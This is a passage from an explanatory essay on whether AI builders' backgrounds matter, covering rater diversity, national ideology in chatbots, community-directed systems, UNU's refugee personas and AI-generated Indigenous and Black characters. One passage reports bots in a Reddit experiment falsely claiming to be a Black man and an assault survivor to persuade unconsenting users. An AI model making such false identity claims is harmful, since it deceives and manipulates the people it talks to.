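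This argument for mixed teams holds even if women are no less biased than men, as long as they are about as accurate and make different mistakes. If one program's errors are much larger than the other's, the average of their predictions can be less accurate than the better program's alone.

But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose that flawed data makes every program overestimate the fishing village's support for the closure by 10 points, and that each program also has errors of its own with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average squared error is

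- 10² + 5² = 125 for one program,
- 10² + 0.9 × 5² = 122.5 for two similar programs,
- 10² + 0.6 × 5² = 115 for two less similar ones.

Data that halved the shared error would reduce a single program's squared error to 5² + 5² = 50. In this example, better data helps much more than the mixed pair, which helps a little.

Chatbot developers don't usually build a model twice and average the results. The closest they come is probably pooling different people's judgments when they collect ratings.

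### Do members rate answers differently?

If members and outsiders give the same ratings, it doesn't matter which of them a developer hires. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked members and outsiders to explain whether messages were offensive, both wrote much the same things. But raters from Bangladesh's majority could easily have missed the posts that Hindu and Chakma contributors found hurtful. The contributors were looking for such posts, so we can't use their collection to estimate how common disagreement is.

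Raters' beliefs can matter as well as their backgrounds. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that raters who were more conservative or held more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American Language as toxic. A developer who picks raters only by race could therefore still get a skewed set of beliefs. Members of the same group can also disagree, as the three native speakers who judged texts for Deas and colleagues did.

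Even where members see things differently, hiring a few of them as raters may not change the labels. Suppose 80% of a group's members find a phrase insulting, and 20% of other people do. With 5 members among 100 raters, about 23 raters will object, and a majority vote will label the phrase harmless. If members make up a fraction *m* of the raters, the share who object is 0.2 + 0.6*m*, so the label changes only when members are more than half of the raters. Any developer could avoid this at no extra cost by counting members' ratings separately.

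### Chatbots from different countries

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) studied 19 chatbot models from eight countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Arab Emirates. The study first circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in January 2026.

The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as politicians, activists and generals, in every official United Nations language the model supported. In a new conversation, they then showed the model its own description and asked how positively the writer seemed to regard the person. Asking for descriptions resembles ordinary use more than a political questionnaire does, because people often ask chatbots who somebody is.

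Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. When the researchers compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese, the American models were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models favored many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

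The title *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) goes further than the evidence, because the study sorted models by company and country and did not measure what their creators believed. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says more carefully in the article that models' viewpoints align with what people commonly perceive their creators' views to be. He adds that the effects may be fairly small in isolation.

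The causes of these differences are also hard to separate, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge, and they didn't try to identify them. A company's country affects the text it trains on, the languages its model supports, the laws it must obey and its own policies about what the model may say. YandexGPT, from Russia, supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may have more influence on it than on a model that supports all six languages. The comparison between American and Chinese models changes both the company's country and the language of the question.

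Models from the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favorable to people associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok was more favorable to people associated with national sovereignty. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's seemed more internationally oriented than Baidu's. So a builder's nationality isn't enough to predict a model's views, even though the study found large differences between countries.

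### Separating data, post-training and law

Later studies have made some progress on causes by holding one factor fixed while varying another. For example, asking the same model the same question in two languages keeps the builder fixed, but it doesn't explain why the answers differ. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers in English, French and Spanish within each of five models, and declines to attribute differences to training data or post-training because outsiders can't observe either.

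Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced one influence on models to their training data. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for text that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites, because other people had copied the text elsewhere. A developer who blocked every state news site would still have trained on most of this text.

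The researchers then gave Llama 2, a model from Meta, extra training on such documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no, citing the "people's democracy".

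Companies in the United States probably didn't set out to promote the Chinese government, but their models show signs of the same influence. When nine people compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, they rated the Chinese answer as more favorable to China in 75.3% of cases. Waight and colleagues also found that across 37 countries, models were more favorable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is a problem for groups whose government writes most of what is published about them, no matter who builds the model.

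Post-training gives builders more direct control. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small open models before and after post-training. They gave the models short stories about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and asked the opposite question so that a tendency to answer "A" couldn't be mistaken for bias toward a country.

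The table shows how the four Chinese companies' models treated China. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favor, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

| Company and model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| 01.AI (Yi) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Three of the four models from Chinese companies moved toward China, and all three from Western companies moved away from it, so six of the seven moved in the direction one would guess from the builder's location. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this lopsided would happen one time in eight, so this is suggestive at best. Only Alibaba's model clearly favored China afterward. Zhipu's "before" version behaved so unlike the others that it may already have had some post-training.

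Alibaba's result is hard to dismiss as chance. Telling the model to be as neutral as possible removed only 36% to 56% of its preference, depending on the question. The model also preferred Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, to another invented country called Bretherland. But Bladon and Bent can't tell whether Alibaba intended this preference, since training a model to be helpful or harmless could shift its preferences by accident.

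The paper's title is too strong, because the data mattered too. Even before post-training, all seven models were slightly more favorable to China when the stories were in Chinese. If each model were equally likely to shift in either direction, all seven would shift the same way only about one time in 64. Quirks of translation could have caused such small shifts, because the researchers used a language model to translate the stories. Still, the shifts fit well with Waight and colleagues' findings.

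Law also influences models, because a company has to obey it whatever its engineers think. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and have forbidden content that harms the nation's image. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused 10% to 60% of the time, while the five American models refused less than 3% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

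All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank on less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just worse in general. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was the only one released before the rules took effect, though its academic origins could also explain its low rate. Pan and Xu note that their study is observational and can't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

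These studies show that the organization matters a great deal. They offer much less evidence that individual builders' backgrounds matter. Presumably most engineers at Alibaba and 01.AI are Chinese, yet post-training moved the two companies' models in opposite directions. And a Tibetan engineer at a Chinese company would have to follow the same rules about Tibet as their colleagues.

### What people on mixed teams report

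de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, asked people who build AI systems about their colleagues. The 25 participants worked on four projects at one software company in Brazil and Portugal. The projects included a sign language translator and a facial recognition system for a cosmetics company.

The researchers sorted what they heard into six roles for diversity, such as spotting bias, encouraging empathy and making decisions fairer, but the stories are more informative than the categories. Several people on the projects said they had learned a lot from deaf colleagues. One said that having a deaf person involved "completely changed the way we worked", and another that the team had rethought the basic design instead of treating accessibility as a detail. A third described changing a dataset to include people with vitiligo,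 a condition that causes pale patches of skin, because standard models had failed to represent them.

Interviews like these can show *how* a member of a group might change a product. In these stories, members influenced the choice of data, the design and the testing, which are decisions that Cowgill's engineers couldn't make. So even if a deaf engineer writes no fairer code than a hearing one, a sign language project could still go badly without any deaf people.

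Interviews can't show how large the effect is, or whether the finished products were any better, since nobody compared them with the work of less diverse teams. The researchers told participants that they were interested in how diversity helps to identify and reduce bias, and they acknowledge that people may have given the answers that sounded best. Nobody mentioned conflict, which other studies of diverse teams have often found. The sample was also not very diverse in every respect, as 20 of the 25 participants were White and one was Black. (The reported length of the interviews is puzzling too. At 23 minutes or more each, they should have produced well over eight hours of recordings, but the paper reports under five.)

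### Systems that communities direct

A community can also direct the work without supplying the engineers. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu. Hawaiʻi's schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and are adopting AI quickly. The teachers therefore need to know when a chatbot misrepresents Hawaiian history, but have little time to check.

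The researchers give the example of asking ChatGPT about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi. It answered that Hawaiians welcomed him at first, that tensions grew, and that his visit "ended tragically" with his death. It left out that he had tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief, and that his crew had brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians. Each statement is accurate enough to pass a simple fact check, so a tester would have to know this history to notice that the answer omitted the harm to Hawaiians.

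The educators designed tools that would identify the sources behind an answer, distinguish Western accounts from Native Hawaiian ones, and flag problems. Existing software can attach sources to answers, but the educators wanted to trace a source's genealogy, meaning where its knowledge came from and who passed it down, because this matters a great deal in Hawaiian culture. An outside developer would probably have added only a list of links.

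Zhao and colleagues conclude that a community should audit AI systems together instead of leaving audits to isolated users. They also think the community should help decide who the auditors are and what an audit should achieve. But the workshops produced designs, so we don't yet know how many errors the tools would catch or whether teachers would have time to use them.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition software. In 2018, it asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences aloud and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It shares data only under a license intended to ensure that Māori benefit from its use. Keoni Mahelona, who led much of the technical work, is Native Hawaiian, not Māori. This fits Salkin's view that a group is sometimes well served by people who don't belong to it, if they answer to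 the group.

Te Hiku, a Māori radio station, has reported that its software transcribes Māori with about 92% accuracy. Finding out whether this is better than what outsiders can do would require running an outside company's software on the same recordings. Even if Te Hiku's software did better, the reason might be its data. Training both systems on the same data would isolate the effect of the builders, but could miss their main advantage. People may have recorded their voices for a Māori station when they would have refused a foreign company. In that case, Te Hiku got better data because of who it was, and there is no clear answer to whether builders or data matter more.

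The study in Bangladesh comes closer to a measured comparison because it tested GPT-4, an outsider's model, with and without the communities' explanations. It used only ten posts, so it is weak evidence about how much such explanations help. But it suggests that a community can improve a model it didn't build if the builder gives it a way to.

### One performer's consent

Emma, a computer-generated person from the company Nuance Labs, appeared in November 2026. The company paid a performer and had their consent, which answers the important complaint that it took a performer's likeness without asking. The consent and payment don't show who built Emma, or whether any group agreed to let it speak for them.

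Suppose a company pays a deaf actor for the right to build an avatar, then sells it to hospitals as the voice of deaf patients. The actor can agree to the use of their face and signing, but even a larger fee wouldn't let them agree on behalf of other deaf people, who never chose them as a spokesperson and may dislike what the avatar tells the hospital.

Deaf engineers working on a signing avatar that presents itself as deaf might notice that its signing is stilted or that it complains too much about being deaf, and the product would be better for it. But their employer could overrule them, so hiring them wouldn't by itself give deaf people a say over the avatar. A hearing team could give deaf people more say by working for an organization of deaf people that approves the avatar's script, tests each new version and can have it switched off.

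## What harm follows, and would accuracy or consent prevent it?

In 2025, a research center at the United Nations University (UNU) built something much like the imaginary avatar for deaf patients, but for refugees. Anyone could visit a website and talk to Amina, a simulated middle-aged woman in the Metche refugee camp in eastern Chad. Visitors could also talk to Abdalla, a simulated commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), one of the two sides in the war that people in the camp had fled.

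### Ask Amina and Ask Abdalla

In *Does the United Nations need agents?*, Albrecht explains how the team built the characters. HeyGen, a commercial service, supplied talking video avatars that ran on OpenAI's language models. Before each reply, the system retrieved relevant passages from the character's own collection of documents, which an AI program that Albrecht calls an "anthropologist agent" had gathered. Each collection held dozens of surveys, reports and studies, and about as many cultural items, including folklore, religious texts, local news and posts from diaspora forums. Most of what the camp's residents had said could therefore reach Amina only through someone else's report.

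To check Amina's accuracy, the team asked Amina 20 questions from four surveys that weren't in its collection. A reply counted as correct if it matched the most common answer in the survey, and 16 of the 20 did. Albrecht calls this a preliminary test and advises caution, because there were few questions and Amina may answer the same question differently the next time.

The published transcript gives more reasons for caution. Amina got eight of the twelve yes-or-no questions right, but always answering yes would have got ten. It got full marks on the other eight questions, though the marking was generous. When asked which of four hazards it had met on the way to Chad, it claimed three, and this counted as correct because one of them was the most common. Two questions asked whether the refugees were mostly women and children, and both replies gave the survey's own figure of 90%. Even if the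 team kept that survey out of the collection, its main finding had evidently reached the model some other way.

Amina's wrong answers matter more than its score. Amina said it had some schooling, but 77% of the women surveyed had none. It said its children had been in school before they fled, but 54% of households reported that theirs weren't in school in 2023. It also said it didn't know whether it had been vaccinated against measles and described vaccination opportunities as limited, but 96.4% of the people surveyed were vaccinated. An agency that trusted these answers might hand out leaflets that many women couldn't read, or pay for a vaccination drive the camp didn't need.

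Nobody compared Abdalla's answers with those of real commanders. Albrecht read through a practice negotiation and judged it typical of talks with armed groups. In the transcript, Abdalla insists on military escorts for aid convoys, but by the third reply accepts a monitoring system with no military presence. (The paper places Abdalla in eastern Sudan, near El Geneina, which is actually in the far west.)

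The team then had the two characters discuss what would make life better in the region. Each endorsed the other's points about education and the safety of women and children. Albrecht was surprised by how much they agreed and suggested that such dialogues could reveal openings for mediation. But the characters may have agreed because both ran on models that OpenAI had trained to be agreeable assistants. Human Rights Watch and others have accused the RSF of crimes against humanity, so a negotiator who practised on Abdalla might expect too much from the RSF itself.

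Albrecht proposes many uses. Aid workers could ask Amina about needs in places where a survey would be slow or dangerous, or use the answers to make a quick case to donors. Diplomats could practise on Abdalla. Forecasters could ask simulations of people about to be displaced where they plan to go.

He defends the personas by comparing them with the alternatives. Without them, there would sometimes be no data at all. Ordinary surveys also have problems, since interpreters are often untrained and people may adjust their answers to suit an outsider who controls their food.

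The audience was skeptical when UNU presented the personas at a workshop. Albrecht (2025), in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, reports that participants thought refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Others worried that the avatars would play down suffering. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* pointed out that the UN itself considers dehumanization a major problem for refugees.

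Albrecht replies that personas should complement contact with refugees, not replace it. The working paper is less firm, because it also suggests using personas instead of older methods in some high-risk situations. It recommends giving refugee-led organizations from Darfur real power to approve or change a persona like Amina, but doesn't report that any of them approved Amina before it went online.

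### What simulated people might be good for

Practice is the easiest use to defend, because a trainee who offends Abdalla hasn't offended a real person. The usual alternative is role-play with colleagues, who may not know much about the RSF either. But a practice partner who gives in too easily can teach bad habits. A useful study would compare trainees who practised with Abdalla to trainees who practised with each other, judging both groups on a new negotiation.

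A persona such as Amina could also help aid workers with an early draft of a survey, as long as refugees answer the final version and the aid workers don't drop questions because the persona's answers were dull.

Amina might also spare people from describing a massacre to one agency after another, but only by reusing what refugees had already told someone. If the people who gave those interviews agreed, agencies could share them directly.

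*GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that speaks for a group does more than a document containing the same material. Chinese students in Japan held a discussion, and a chatbot based on that discussion then spoke for them while Japanese students worked together on a task. Other Japanese students got the material as a document. Attitudes improved on most measures in both groups of Japanese students. The chatbot seemed to do more to reduce anxiety and help people see the Chinese students' point of view, but none of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant.

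In interviews, the students who had read the document expressed more empathy for what the Chinese students had lived through, and more interest in meeting them. Those who had used the chatbot thought more about how the Chinese students saw *them*. Some relied on the chatbot to imagine the other side's view for them, and they found it hard to see individuals behind the group. So a few pages by real refugees might serve much of Amina's purpose.

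In *synthetic contact*, a person talks with a chatbot that plays a typical member of an opposing group. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that these conversations made people less hostile to the other political party. One of the experiments compared them with equally polite AI conversations about something non-political. Less hostility is a benefit, but it doesn't mean that people came away with a more accurate picture of the other party, since a flattering caricature might have the same effect.

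### Jarren, the Bush Legend

In December 2025, Keagan Mason, a South African living in New Zealand, began posting videos in which an AI-generated Aboriginal man called Jarren introduces AI-generated Australian animals. Te Ao Māori News' *No Mob, No Country* reported in January 2026 that his Bush Legend accounts had 92,000 followers on Facebook, 89,000 on Instagram and 25,000 on TikTok. Many followers seemed to think Jarren was real.

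The accounts partly disclosed that the host was AI-generated. Their descriptions mentioned AI-generated visuals, and some videos had a watermark or a caption. But Guenzler (2026) reported in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* that the videos lacked Meta's AI label and that filters deleted comments calling the videos AI. Mason asked followers to subscribe for $2.99 a month. His previous project had used AI-generated Māori avatars to present made-up news.

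Tamika Worrell, who teaches Critical Indigenous Studies at Macquarie University and whose family is from Gamilaroi Country, criticized the videos in an article that Live Science republished as *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*. She calls them "AI Blakface" and objects that their maker isn't accountable to any Aboriginal community. She argues that money made from a community's likeness should go to that community. She also thinks such characters let other Australians enjoy a more palatable version of Aboriginal people without dealing with real ones. Some comments she read praised Jarren while denigrating all other Indigenous people.

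Mason didn't respond to Guenzler's request for comment, but posted a video in which Jarren answers the critics. "I'm not here to represent any culture or group," the character says, adding that the channel is just about animal stories. Worrell asks why, in that case, the channel needs an Aboriginal man.

The reply is partly right, because a fact about a snake is equally true whoever presents it. But Jarren often appears in ochre body paint, with didgeridoo music, and viewers may well assume that he learned about the animals from his elders. On Salkin's account, an audience can make someone a representative without that person's consent, so a disclaimer wouldn't settle whether Jarren is one, even if every viewer heard it.

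Jarren is a video character, and the reports don't establish whether Mason wrote all his lines himself, so the case isn't evidence about whether a language model can describe Aboriginal people accurately. But it shows that one outsider can use an Aboriginal character to deliver a message and reach a large audience within weeks. That would be just as easy if a language model wrote the scripts.

### Reactions to a borrowed dialect or identity

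*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react when a chatbot talks like their own group. The participants were 498 Black Americans who use African American English (also called African American Language) and 487 LGBTQ+ people who use queer slang. Each person watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the color of a woman's watch. A chatbot offered suggestions in standard English for one video and in the person's dialect or slang for the other. People could accept the suggestions or work out the answers alone. GPT-4 wrote the chatbot's phrases in advance, and the researchers kept only those that at least four of five judges matched to the right dialect or slang.

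The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, for the roughly 400 people in each group who recognized the style. Positive numbers favor standard English, and an asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Measure | African American English | Queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | 0.12 | 0.08* |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.03* |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.07* |
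| Lower frustration | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Sense of a social presence | −0.05* | −0.23 |
| Overall preference | 0.44 | 0.01* |

Black participants preferred standard English fairly clearly, but the other effects were small. Their comments also varied more than the averages show. One participant disliked the idea of AI using the dialect, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". But about 9% of comments called the dialect version relatable, and only 1.4% called it disrespectful.

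Some of the dislike may be about quality. In Finch, Paek and colleagues' *Finding A Voice* (2025), three models rewrote a chatbot's side of 100 conversations in weak, medium or strong dialect. Twelve students who regularly use the dialect rated the results. Standard English got the best scores on every measure, and strong dialect did worst. The models were supposed to write as a middle-aged African American woman, but raters noted that most sounded more like a young man.

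Eight students then rated spoken versions and preferred an African American voice reading standard English to a standard American voice reading the same words. This suggests that they objected less to a chatbot sounding Black than to the way it wrote. But with only eight raters and one recorded speaker per voice, they may just have liked the particular African American speaker more.

A chatbot can use a group's dialect without claiming to belong to the group, but researchers at the University of Zurich had bots make false claims of identity to people who hadn't agreed to take part. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that the bots posted more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator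 objects that bots claimed to be a Black man and a survivor of sexual assault. The university told 404 Media that the results wouldn't be published (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The experiment therefore deceived people without showing the public how much more persuasive a false identity makes an argument.

### False beliefs about a group

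Researchers have measured misportrayal and flattening in models' answers, but not how much either changes what audiences believe. The only evidence for that is reported cases. *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions* (Greene, 2026) describes TikTok videos from November 2025 in which AI-generated Black women boasted about selling their food stamps. Users had made the videos with OpenAI's Sora, and Fox News covered the story as real before correcting it.

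Chatbots could spread false beliefs less noticeably, since some people use them to learn about other people. Some users of companion chatbots told Wang and colleagues in interviews that they wanted a companion of another race for the perspective they associated with that race. If the chatbot's answers are a caricature, these users have no obvious way to tell.

### Lost audiences and income

The clearest numbers concern AI-generated influencers. Riya Ulan, a model based in Malaysia, found that an account had replaced her face with an artificial, very dark-skinned one in videos she had posted. The Namibian's *AI videos of sexualised black women removed from TikTok after BBC investigation* reports that one altered video got 35 million views on TikTok and 173 million on Instagram, about 47 times as many as her original. The account's links led to paid sexual content.

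The BBC and Riddance, a publication about AI, identified 60 accounts that used AI-generated Black women in this way. After the BBC contacted the platforms in March 2026, TikTok banned 20 accounts and nine disappeared from Instagram.

Black Enterprise's *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* reported in June 2026 that more removals followed an investigation by Glamour UK. TikTok said it had taken down multiple accounts, and Meta said it had removed those that broke its rules. Josephine, a creator in Sierra Leone, had told Glamour that an AI copy of her dance video had far more views than her own.

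TikTok cited its rules against promoting sexual services, using private individuals' content without permission, spam and impersonation. None of these rules prohibits a white man from inventing a Black woman. He would apparently comply with them if he created her from scratch, labeled the account as AI and avoided sexual content.

The copies' view counts don't measure how many people would otherwise have watched Ulan or Josephine, and most of those viewers might never have come across either of them. Te Ao Māori News reports that Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, told the broadcaster NITV that Jarren "takes space from real First Nations voices". That is plausible, since people have limited time to watch wildlife videos, but nobody has measured what Indigenous rangers lost. If one follower in a hundred subscribed, Mason would take in about $6,000 a month, some of which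 might otherwise have gone to those rangers.

### Control over cultural knowledge

A community can lose control of its knowledge even if nobody is misled or loses money. Janke points out that AI has no kinship or cultural obligations and so cannot respect rules about who may share a story or an image. Corey Tutt, a Kamilaroi man who founded the science charity DeadlyScience, worries about AI-generated faces that resemble people who have died.

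The reports on Jarren describe a loss of control. An outsider chose the paint, the jewelry and the music, and no community is known to have agreed. The reports give no example of sacred knowledge being exposed, so that harm is a fear in this case. Guenzler's article describes the body paint as random. A more accurate version could be worse, since it might reproduce a real design that only certain people may wear.

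### Decisions based on simulated views

This harm is also mostly hypothetical. Albrecht's paper describes a pilot and doesn't report that any agency moved food or money because of Amina's answers. But the tests in earlier sections give good reason to expect mistakes if one did.

A persona can help an agency when it is used in place of guessing and hurt it when it is used in place of asking. Suppose the agency has to decide which of two needs is more urgent. A survey gives the right answer 95% of the time, a persona 70% and a guess 50%. If the agency can run a survey in 60% of crises and guesses in the rest, it is right in

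0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% of them.

If the agency still runs surveys in 60% of crises and replaces its guesses with a persona in the rest, it is right 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85% of the time. But personas cost a fraction of what surveys do, and if the agency therefore runs surveys in only a quarter of crises, it is right 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 70% ≈ 76% of the time, slightly less often than with no persona. Albrecht's defence therefore depends on whether agencies keep funding surveys once they have a cheaper option.

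### What each remedy could do

*Accuracy* would help most with false beliefs and bad decisions, but it has to include the range of views. A character that always gave the most common answer would have scored 20 out of 20 on Albrecht's test and still hidden the 46% of households that gave a different answer about schooling.

Consent would have allowed Ulan to be paid for her videos, as the performer behind Emma was paid for their likeness. But only a community can license its ceremonies, and consent doesn't improve accuracy.

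Builders who belong to the group might notice mistakes, and at least some of the income would go to its members. But an Aboriginal developer from one nation has no more authority over another nation's designs than Mason has. Also, no experiment has compared what audiences believe after using a character built by insiders with what they believe after using a version built by outsiders.

Platforms have adopted disclosure more readily than any other remedy. Clarke (2026), in *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*, reports that Instagram will recommend AI-generated influencer profiles less if they don't disclose what they are. That should help real creators if viewers prefer real people. It does less to change what viewers believe about a group, because a viewer can know that Jarren is artificial and still think that Aboriginal men are like him. Critics also objected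 to Liv even though it was labelled as AI.

Some evidence suggests that labels can change how much people trust a model without changing how much it influences them. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), labeling a model as Chinese lowered people's human-like trust in it but barely changed how well it persuaded them. That label was about nationality, so the result may not apply to a label that says "AI".

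In the table, "untested" means that the answer depends on how people would behave, which the studies discussed here don't measure. The other entries follow from the nature of each harm.

| Harm | Accuracy | Consent | Insider builders | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about the group | Removes it, if the range of views is right too | Doesn't remove it | May reduce it (untested) | May reduce it (untested) |
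| Lost audience and income | Doesn't remove it, and may make it worse (untested) | Compensates only the people it pays | Keeps some income in the group | May reduce it (untested) |
| Lost control over cultural knowledge | Doesn't remove it, and may make it worse | Removes it, if the community agrees and can withdraw | Removes it only if they answer to the community | Doesn't remove it |
| Decisions based on simulated views | Prevents errors, but gives members no say | Can give members a say, but doesn't prevent errors | May prevent some errors (untested), but gives members no say | May make officials more careful (untested) |
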